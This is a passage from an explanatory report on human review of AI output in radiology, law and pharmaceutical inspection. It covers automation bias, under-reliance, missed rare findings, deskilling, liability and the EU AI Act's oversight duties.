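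CheXpert dates from 2019, and a better program would probably take over more of the cases. The specialists' verdict is also an opinion and could be wrong, though the conclusions held when Agarwal and colleagues defined that verdict in other ways. The participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the X-rays, so carelessness in an experiment with no real patients probably doesn't explain the result. But the participants had no chance to learn from months of outcomes, as hospital staff might.

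Several other researchers reanalysed the data in 2026. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, covered 15 findings and counted an answer as correct if the radiologist's and the specialists' probabilities were on the same side of 50%. By this measure, accuracy rose from 90.1% without AI to 90.6% with it, so AI prevented about one error in 19. Radiologists who were less accurate without AI tended to gain more from it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy gained more. These are associations, so they don't prove that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them use AI.

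*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) again finds that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds that they took longer with AI, and notes that they needed time to read its output and enter their answers even when they agreed with it. According to *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026), the AI outperformed the radiologist on only some cases, and its advice helped on only some. A system that assigns each case to the best reader could use these differences.

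*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for making such assignments and choosing what to show the person. It cites an earlier experiment in which people did better when they knew that the AI had passed a case to them but didn't see the AI's answer. All five papers take their evidence on radiologists from the same experiment, so they can't independently confirm its results.

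### Lung-clot scans in ordinary practice

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied real patients instead, using 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read before and after a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the worklist and shows an orange alert.

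Radiologists agreed with the software 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it found one. Overall they agreed on 96.7% of scans. But because about nine in ten scans show no clot, they would have agreed on about 81% even if they had diagnosed clots at random at the same overall rate.

Radiologists overrode 30% of the software's clot alarms in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned from experience that the alarms were usually correct, or they may have stopped checking them carefully, a form of automation bias. The study can't show which explanation is right, because it has no independent record of which alarms were correct.

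Later scans give limited evidence about who was right when the radiologist and the software disagreed. When a radiologist had rejected the software's alarm and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the software agreed that there was no clot in 65% of the second scans and that there was one in 31%. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software hadn't flagged, both found no clot in 54% of the second scans. This doesn't prove that those radiologists were wrong, since treatment may have dissolved the clot. Fewer than 4% of all patients had a second scan in that time, and they were probably not typical.

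The average number of these scans each radiologist read per month rose from 5.3 to 10.4, while the time from the doctor's order to the diagnosis stayed at about 3.6 hours. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that AI made the workflow more efficient, but the total number of scans tripled between 2013 and 2020, mostly before the software arrived, so the later average would have been higher anyway. The 3.6 hours also include the wait for the scanner, so that figure is a poor measure of reading speed. Faster sorting can't explain much either, because the typical radiologist had opened the scan before nearly every alert arrived.

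Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged. Deaths within a year barely changed, from 11.7% to 11.8% of patients, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%. That rise is more than five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is not good evidence that the software harmed anyone, though, because the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75% over the same period, so the patients may have been sicker, and some of the later scans took place during the pandemic. For the same reasons, stable mortality would not have shown that the software was safe.

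An observational study like this one can't show what would have happened to the same patients without AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to get closer to an answer by comparing sites that already had the software with sites still waiting for it, since the eight sites started at different times between August 2019 and July 2022. This will compare radiologists with AI to radiologists without it, so it won't show whether the software would have done better alone.

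### Separating the roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the experiment with 227 radiologists, and the physician Eric Topol argue that radiologists and AI should mostly stop sharing the same judgement. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes their three models:

- **AI first:** AI does the opening part of the work, such as collecting the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
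- **Doctor first:** The radiologist makes the diagnosis, and AI then writes the report and recommends follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** AI handles some cases alone, a radiologist handles others alone, and the two work together on the rest.

A department can change whether AI or the doctor goes first at different times of day. A trauma centre might have AI review chest X-rays first overnight, and have the doctor review them first when teaching trainees.

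Dividing cases between AI and radiologists can produce fewer errors than either would make alone, even if they never work on the same case. Suppose a department has 600 easy cases and 400 hard ones. AI misreads 1% of the easy cases and 15% of the hard ones, while radiologists misread 2% and 8%. AI alone would make 66 errors and radiologists alone would make 44, but giving the easy cases to AI and the hard ones to radiologists would reduce the total to 38.

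| Who reads the cases | Errors in easy cases | Errors in hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reads all | 6 | 60 | 66 |
| Radiologists read all | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| AI reads easy cases, radiologists read hard ones | 6 | 32 | 38 |

The department makes the fewest errors when it divides the cases, and its radiologists read 400 cases instead of 1,000. It has to identify the hard cases, but not perfectly. If it mistakenly gives 40 of them to AI, it can expect about three more errors, which is still better than having radiologists read everything. The other two models need the same checks as any AI draft.

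There is little direct evidence for role separation. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled divided a task between people and AI in advance. The average effect was a gain of 0.22 over the better member alone, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss. The Swedish MASAI trial suggests that sharing cases can work well, but it had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show whether radiologists with AI do better than AI alone. Rajpurkar and Topol themselves want hospitals to run pilots that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes.

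### The case for leaving the radiologist out

If AI is more accurate than the available radiologist, and the radiologist can't tell when the AI is wrong, human review costs money and makes the results worse. Keeping the radiologist in that case leads to missed diagnoses and longer waits, even though it may seem cautious. Where no radiologist is available, patients may get no reading without AI.

This argument is strongest for normal chest X-rays, which are common and usually need no further action. Keen's *Automation, not replacement* reports a conference talk in which Stanford radiologist Nancy Pham said ChestLink was already in clinical use. The product identifies normal chest X-rays without human oversight so that radiologists can focus on the rest. Pham gave its precision as 99.9%, meaning one in 1,000 of the X-rays it labels normal is abnormal.

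At that rate, a radiologist who reads 1,000 of these X-rays will find one abnormal image at most. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment averaged 2.8 minutes per patient, so reading 1,000 would take more than 46 hours. Even at 30 seconds each, it would take over eight hours. Some of the rare abnormalities would be harmless, and the radiologist would miss others. Radiologists' time is also getting scarcer. Keen reports that the share of American radiologists who leave their jobs each year rose from 5.3% in 2013 to 8.5% in 2022, and that about 19% of European radiologists will retire within five years.

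The evidence for ChestLink is weaker than the argument. Keen cites no study for the 99.9% figure. ChestLink has a CE mark, which a manufacturer needs to sell a medical device in the European Union, but the mark doesn't show that patients do better. The FDA has cleared LumineticsCore, another autonomous product that Pham named, but it screens for diabetic eye disease, not chest problems. It recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

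In the United States, a hospital that let AI read chest X-rays alone would also lose its Medicare payment for them. The FDA's discussion paper on generative devices sets no requirements for autonomous software.

### What AI alone might miss

**Different patients or equipment** can make a high precision figure misleading. Suppose a program labels 40% of healthy patients' X-rays normal, along with 0.36% of abnormal ones. In a clinic where 10% of 100,000 X-rays are abnormal, it labels 36,000 X-rays normal correctly and 36 wrongly, so its precision, the share of its "normal" labels that are correct, is 99.9%. In a hospital where half of 100,000 X-rays are abnormal, the same program labels 20,000 normal correctly and 180 wrongly, so about one in 112 of its "normal" X-rays is abnormal. A new scanner can also change how often the program makes mistakes. These are good reasons to test the program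 locally and to keep having radiologists read a sample of its normal X-rays, but not necessarily every one.

AI's performance on **rare findings** is harder to test. If a disease appears in one X-ray in 20,000, a test on 10,000 images will probably contain no example of it. CheXpert covers 14 conditions, whereas radiologists in the experiment assessed more than 100, so low probabilities for all 14 don't mean an X-ray is normal. A radiologist who has never seen a disease can still notice that something looks wrong and ask a colleague. Tara Retson, another radiologist at the conference, warned that AI "fails in ways that we don't expect", which makes it hard to choose in advance which cases people should check.

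A program repeats its mistakes, so a different kind of reader is valuable, but **correlated errors** mean that a radiologist offers less protection than the 2% calculation suggests. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, radiologists' estimates tended to rise and fall with the AI's even among patients with the same correct diagnosis, so the two probably make many of the same mistakes. The overlap isn't complete, though, because when the AI gave two patients similar probabilities, radiologists still tended to give a higher one to the patient who had the condition. A hospital can protect this independent information by having the radiologist record an opinion before seeing the AI's.

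**Information beyond the image** is the radiologist's clearest advantage in the experiment. A cloudy area on an X-ray often comes from pneumonia, but if the patient has no cough, cancer becomes more likely. CheXpert receives only the image, and Agarwal and colleagues explain that privacy rules and practical difficulties have kept clinical histories out of such training data. This advantage may not last, because a program that combined the history with the image could make the same inference. Pham already uses generative AI to summarise long patient histories. A hospital that wants to keep a radiologist for this reason should check that the radiologist has the history and the time to read it.

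### Testing complementarity in law and drug testing

The legal and pharmaceutical studies described earlier do not answer this question. The randomized trials with law students compared students with AI to students without it, so they show that AI helps students but not whether students with AI do better than AI alone. The Knapp test for injectable drugs compares a machine with human inspectors and does not cover an inspector who uses the machine.

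A law firm could run its own test with old research questions to which it knows the answers. It would give them to lawyers alone, AI alone and lawyers with AI, and have someone grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. About 200 questions per group would usually be enough to tell 80% accuracy from 90%. The firm would need about 1,350 per group to tell 90% from 93%, more than most firms could manage. The results might also differ by task. Based on Vaccaro and colleagues' averages, a lawyer is more likely to improve a draft than a yes-or-no decision about whether a document is relevant.

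A drug maker can run a similar test with vials whose defects it knows, but first it has to decide which vials the inspector will see. Suppose a machine rejects 90 of 100 defective vials, along with 200 good ones. An inspector re-examines the rejects and returns 180 good vials to the batch, along with five defective ones by mistake. Together they catch 85 defective vials, five fewer than the machine alone, but reject only 20 good ones instead of 200. Even a perfect inspector could not catch more defects than the machine this way, because the inspector never sees the ten defective vials that the machine accepted.

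## Over-reliance, inattention and loss of skill

A reviewer can let through a defective vial, a cancer or a false citation even when it is in front of them. This happens in four main ways, which have different causes.

| Failure | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice (automation bias) | The advice is usually right, and checking it takes effort | A radiologist notices a suspicious shadow but accepts the software's "benign" rating |
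| Rejecting correct advice | The reviewer trusts their own judgement too much, or has seen too many false alarms | An analyst dismisses a real contamination alarm because the last ten were false |
| Missing a rare problem | The reviewer expects to find nothing and stops looking too soon | An inspector passes a cracked vial after thousands of good ones |
| Lacking the skill to judge | The reviewer lost the skill through disuse, or never learned it | A lawyer who has always relied on AI summaries can't tell whether a court decision supports the client |

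Over-reliance, inattention and loss of skill can each explain the same mistake. If software rates a mammogram normal and the radiologist passes it despite a visible cancer, the radiologist may have trusted the rating, searched too briefly or failed to recognise the cancer.

A hospital can separate these causes by testing radiologists on similar images under different conditions. If they miss many cancers without AI, even when half the images show cancer, they lack skill. If they find the cancers in that test but miss them when cancer is as rare as in ordinary screening, the cause is rarity. If they miss cancers only when the software has rated the image normal, the cause is automation bias.

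### Following wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

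| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) and the years of experience from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). On images where the AI's suggestion was right, the three groups did almost equally well. A manager who tested them only on those images would have seen little difference between a beginner and someone with 15 years of practice.

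This kind of experiment depends on planted errors, because real AI errors may be rare and often go undiscovered until much later. Researchers know where the planted errors are and can include enough of them to measure the effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists at every level of experience.

The experiment can't show how often this happens in a hospital. The very experienced group's results imply an overall accuracy of about 71% if 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the 40 test images, and about 82% if only 1% are wrong. The experiment therefore probably overstates how many mistakes wrong advice causes per thousand mammograms. But radiologists who hardly ever saw a wrong suggestion might follow one more readily, so the experiment may understate how dangerous each one is.

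The experiment also had no readings without a suggestion, so the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. For instance, if the beginners would have rated 60% of cases correctly by themselves, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, adds that the radiologists' answers had no consequences for patients. It also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Part of automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice. Training doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. In a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received some wrong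 suggestions from an LLM reasoned less accurately than those who received none. The trial included no untrained doctors, so the course may still have helped.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a smaller experiment with subtler errors. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of a real AI program's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed a wrong one in 36.1% of cases. When they gave their own opinion first, they still switched from a correct opinion to the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that forming an opinion first is not enough protection against the AI's errors.

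Both rates fell by about half when the radiologists saw heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the program. But they used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

Experience may not always protect readers as it did in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study in which older software for marking suspicious areas raised the sensitivity of the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points but lowered that of the six best by 14.5 points. This may be because good readers find more of the cancers that software misses, so their sensitivity falls further if they rely on it.

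### When the AI gives no warning

Automation bias includes assuming that nothing is wrong when the AI flags nothing. Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tracked the eye movements of ten readers as they read mammograms without AI and then read them again with it six weeks later. On the cancers that the AI did not mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

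This comparison is more direct than Dratsch and colleagues' because it includes readings without AI. The test set was still artificial, since the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, and only 14 of those errors were missed cancers. The readers' eye movements changed very little. On the cancers the AI missed, they fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. They may have looked at many of these cancers but decided they were probably harmless because the AI hadn't marked them.

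The AI's false alarms did less damage than its misses. Readers did better with AI than without it on images of healthy women that the AI had wrongly marked. Unlike a missing mark, a false mark gives the reader something specific to examine and reject.

One proposed remedy for automation bias is for the AI to withhold advice that is likely to be wrong, so that the person decides alone. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 clinicians, who read about real hospital patients with severe breathing problems and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

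Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. In the other group, a message that the model deferred to the clinician replaced the predictions that were wrong. The researchers could identify these because they already knew the diagnoses. They also withheld a few correct predictions, since no real system would choose perfectly. On the decisions for which the AI's advice was a candidate for withholding, the results were:

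| | No AI | Mostly wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The second row is a share of the cases in which the patient didn't need the treatment, and the third is a share of those in which the patient did. Withholding the advice removed the extra unneeded treatments. But clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong advice, and significantly more than without AI.

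They seem to have taken the message to mean "probably not", even though each had ticked a box to confirm that it didn't mean that. Jabbour and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the conditions for which the AI did give a prediction came to mind more easily. Withholding advice helped in an earlier conservation experiment that they cite, but the AI in that experiment gave either a full answer or none.

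Familiarity may reduce the problem. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by only 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to compare these groups reliably, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. It also tested withholding advice that researchers knew was wrong. A hospital's system would have to choose which advice to withhold based on the AI's own uncertainty, so it would still show some wrong advice to which the AI assigned high confidence.

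### Rejecting correct advice

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI too little weight on average, so under-reliance is also a danger. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls the tendency to reject information from AI "algorithmic aversion".

False alarms encourage under-reliance. If most of the software's alarms are false, as in the earlier screening example, a radiologist will be right to reject most of them, but may reject a real one out of habit. Early mistakes by the software may be especially damaging. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites experiments in which people who saw an algorithm fail at the start relied on it too little afterwards.

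Warning staff about automation bias can therefore backfire if it only makes them more suspicious. Suppose an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 cases, so a reviewer who accepts every answer makes 50 errors. After a warning, the reviewer corrects 30 of those errors but also rejects 5% of the correct answers. This adds about 48 new errors and raises the total to 68. The warning helps only if the reviewer learns to tell which answers are wrong.

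### Missing what is rare

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the **low-prevalence effect**. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did.

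There are two main explanations. People who rarely find anything stop searching each picture sooner. They also demand stronger evidence before reporting a find, because an ambiguous shape is more likely to be harmless when the target is rare. This second change is partly reasonable. It reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe later found the same effect in radiologists, in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't See It* (2013). They slipped test mammograms into a hospital's normal screening work, where cancer was rare, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. In a separate session where half the images showed cancer, radiologists missed 12% of the same cancers.

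Sorting can make this better or worse. At Bernstein and colleagues' highest threshold, cancer was almost three times as common among the remaining mammograms as before sorting, which may help radiologists a little. But a radiologist who reads the low-scoring mammograms has even less reason to expect cancer.

The effect also weakens the Knapp test for machines that inspect injectable drugs. The test set contains many defective vials, so inspectors probably do better on it than on the production line. Suppose they reject 85% of the serious defects in the test but only 70% on the line. A machine that rejects 80% in both places would fail the test, even though it would catch more defects on the line than the inspectors do.

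AI errors are themselves rare targets for a reviewer. The earlier break-even point of one error in 600 items assumed that a reviewer always catches 60% of errors. If the reviewer catches only 40% once errors become rare, the break-even point rises to one in 400. So as AI improves, the value of human review may fall faster than the error rate alone would suggest.

A related failure is **inattentional blindness**, in which people overlook something obvious because they are looking for something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. Researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists did not notice it. AI that marks every abnormality could draw attention to unexpected findings, but AI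 that marks only nodules might narrow the search further.

### Losing skill through disuse

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic argument about automation and skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators had begun to supervise controls that they used to work by hand. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate what they can and leave a person to monitor the system and take over when it fails.
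2. People keep a skill only by using it, and automation removes most of the practice.
3. The system tends to fail in unusual conditions, so whoever takes over needs more skill than an ordinary operator did.
4. The first supervisors cope because they learned the work before automation. Their successors never had that chance.

The more reliable a system is, the less practice its supervisors get, so a company may have to spend the most on training supervisors for its most reliable systems.

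The argument applies only if the person still needs the skill. Few people now do long division well, but this rarely matters because calculators are reliable. The argument also depends on how the person works with the AI. A radiologist who reads every scan before looking at the software's marks still practises reading, as does a lawyer who reads every cited decision, but someone who only approves finished conclusions doesn't get that practice.

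The most direct evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark these on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. It compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and in the three months after.

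The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that over-reliance on AI might partly explain it.

The study has serious weaknesses. It had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software, and the patients seen before and after its introduction were different people. The decline remained after statistical adjustment for some of these differences, but Sánchez points out that changes over time, in the season or in the mix of patients could still explain it. Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may have just paid less attention when the usual marks were missing, without losing any skill.

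A later Norwegian trial found no such decline, as reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
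|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after using the AI differed significantly from its rate before. This is reassuring but does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. They also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden any loss.

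The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would do little to help a hospital that uses AI every day and needs its doctors to cope when the software fails.

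Measuring what Wang and Baiocchi call the **skilling effect** would settle the question. This is the difference between how well people perform when they lose an AI they have been using and how well they would perform at that point if they had never used it. To measure it, researchers have to randomly assign some people to work without AI throughout and others to use it and then give it up. Neither colonoscopy study did this. Of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt at all with how users change over time.

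### How junior staff learn

A senior radiologist may forget how to judge a difficult scan, but a trainee who leans on AI may never learn. Randazzo and colleagues studied how styles of AI use affect learning in *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators* (2025), based on a field experiment with 244 management consultants. They identified three styles:

- **Cyborgs** worked with the AI throughout, questioning its answers and asking it to revise them. They developed skill in using AI.
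- **Centaurs** kept control of the problem and gave the AI selected tasks. They deepened their knowledge of the business.
- **Self-automators** handed over the whole task and accepted the result with little change. They developed neither kind of skill.

The consultants chose their own styles, so these differences may come from the people rather than the styles. Those who already knew more may have been more likely to keep control. The study also covered only a short exercise, so it provides little evidence about skill after years of work.

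*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports stronger evidence, from an experiment that randomly assigned the type of help given to nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that they all took unaided. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did even better in practice, and about as well on the exam as students without AI. Professional trainees may behave differently, but the result shows that good work produced with AI can conceal poor learning.

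In Dratsch and colleagues' radiology experiment, the least experienced readers followed wrong AI suggestions most often. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a mistake by trainees that a supervisor would miss by checking only their image ratings. In 19.4% of the cases in which they had rated a breast image correctly, they still chose the wrong next step for the patient, in line with a wrong AI estimate.

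AI can also help trainees learn to detect abnormalities. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI marks later performed better colonoscopies than doctors who trained without them. The study looked back at only six doctors, so individual differences could easily explain the result. Still, immediate feedback plausibly helps. A trainee radiologist who records an opinion, sees the AI's answer and then learns the final diagnosis gets more feedback than one who reads scans alone.

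Direct evidence on junior lawyers is scarcer. The randomized trials with law students graded the work the students produced with AI, but didn't test what they could do without it months later. The concern is that junior lawyers learn from document review, legal research and first drafts, which are also the tasks AI does best. An associate who reads hundreds of court decisions learns to notice when one doesn't quite fit, the skill needed to catch a misstated source in an AI draft.

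A law firm also has a weak incentive to preserve this training. It pays for the hours an associate spends on research that AI could do faster, but the associate may later take the skill to a competitor. If every firm relies on the others to train juniors, too few lawyers will eventually be able to check the AI's work.

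## Who answers for an error: duties, blame and liability

When a reviewer lets an AI error through, people ask who was responsible. The question can mean four different things:

- who caused the harm
- who had a duty to prevent it
- whom people blame for it
- who is liable, meaning who must pay compensation or face a sanction

### One missed tumour

Suppose a hospital buys software that marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays, and expects its radiologists to read 60 X-rays an hour. The software marks nothing on one man's X-ray. A radiologist looks at it for a minute, misses a faint tumour and signs a report that the lungs are clear. Ten months later another doctor finds the cancer, which has spread.

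Several parties helped cause the delay. The maker's software failed to mark the tumour, the radiologist failed to see it, and the hospital's schedule left little time to look. The radiologist had a duty to read with reasonable care, the hospital to choose suitable software and set a workable schedule, and the maker to test its product and disclose what it misses. A party can fulfil its duty and still contribute to the delay. For example, if most careful radiologists would have missed this tumour, the one who signed the report did nothing wrong.

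The man's family will probably blame the radiologist anyway, because the radiologist's name is on the report and the family may never have heard of the software. Liability is harder to establish. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) that a patient in either the United States or Germany has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. A hospital that employs the radiologist usually has to pay for the radiologist's negligence.

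| | If most careful radiologists would have seen the tumour | If most would have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Helped cause the delay | Maker, radiologist, hospital | Maker, radiologist, hospital |
| Broke a duty | Radiologist, perhaps the hospital | Perhaps the hospital or maker |
| Likely to get the blame | Radiologist | Radiologist |
| Liable | Radiologist or employer | Perhaps nobody, or the maker if the software was defective |

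*The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article about the UK and Ireland, observed that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable for AI in healthcare. This may change in the European Union, where a new Product Liability Directive treats software put on the market after 9 December 2026 as a product. Htin points to a presumption in the directive for cases where an AI system is too complex for victims to show how it harmed them. If they can show that a link is likely, the developer has to disprove it.

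Radiologists disagree about who should be liable. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm from an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### What a signature commits someone to

American hospitals that treat Medicare patients must have radiologists sign their reports. By signing, a radiologist adopts the findings, including any that AI drafted, but does not guarantee that they are correct. The legal test is what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances with the knowledge and resources available. AI could therefore change the test, since a radiologist who ignores a good program that everyone else uses may come to look careless.

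**Rule 11** of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign every brief filed in a federal civil case. Anyone who files a brief, or later argues from it, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into it, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious case for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. A lawyer who honestly believes the brief but has made no reasonable inquiry still breaks the rule. The court can sanction the lawyer, the firm or the client, and a firm normally shares responsibility for what its lawyers file. The rule is decades older than ChatGPT, but it already covers invented citations because the lawyer's duty is the same whoever or whatever wrote the draft.

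Rule 26(g), not Rule 11, covers the documents that each side hands over before trial, and it also requires a lawyer to sign after a reasonable inquiry. No lawyer could vouch for each of 80,000 emails that software discarded, so in practice the lawyer signs for the search, including a person's review of a sample of the discarded emails.

The American Bar Association, whose model rules of conduct most states adapt, explained in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. Lawyers must understand what a tool does badly, protect clients' secrets when they use it, supervise colleagues who use it and charge only for time they spend. How much of the output they must verify depends on the tool and the task. If a lawyer has tested a program on some of a client's contracts and found its summaries accurate, the lawyer may not need to read the rest. For a court filing,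 the lawyer has to check the citations and correct any false statements. The opinion is advice and doesn't bind courts, but it gives lawyers reasonable guidance on how carefully to check.

In the European Union, a **Qualified Person** certifies in a register that the manufacturer made and checked each drug batch as the law and the product's marketing authorisation require. Annex 16 of the EU's manufacturing guide lets Qualified Persons rely on other people's work and on the company's quality system, provided they have continuing assurance that this reliance is justified. A Qualified Person therefore doesn't have to look at the tablets that a camera accepted, but does need current evidence that the camera works. The company that holds the marketing authorisation remains ultimately responsible for the product. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person while investigating them for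 neglecting these duties.

The directive behind this role is about to be replaced. The European Parliament gave final approval to a reform of EU medicines law on 25 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs*. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to sign the new directive, which takes effect 20 days after publication (CursDeGuvernare's *Noi norme europene pentru industria pharma*). The new directive keeps the role. It moves the required qualifications to an annex but does not really relax them, according to *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, a news item from ECA, an organisation that trains drug-quality staff.

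By signing, a radiologist thus vouches for a personal judgement, a lawyer for an inquiry, and a Qualified Person for a system that other people run. When AI takes over part of the work, a Qualified Person can rely on a well-tested machine and still keep that promise, but a radiologist who signs a reading without looking at the image cannot.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also regulates human oversight, but it places the duties on companies and institutions. **Article 14** requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do so must be able to:

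- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the amount of oversight should match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article specifies who compensates an injured patient.

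These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including many medical devices. An amending law postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Exactly which systems count as high-risk is also unsettled. The European Commission has consulted on guidelines, and Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the trade association MedTech Europe fears legal uncertainty for devices that combine AI with fixed rules.

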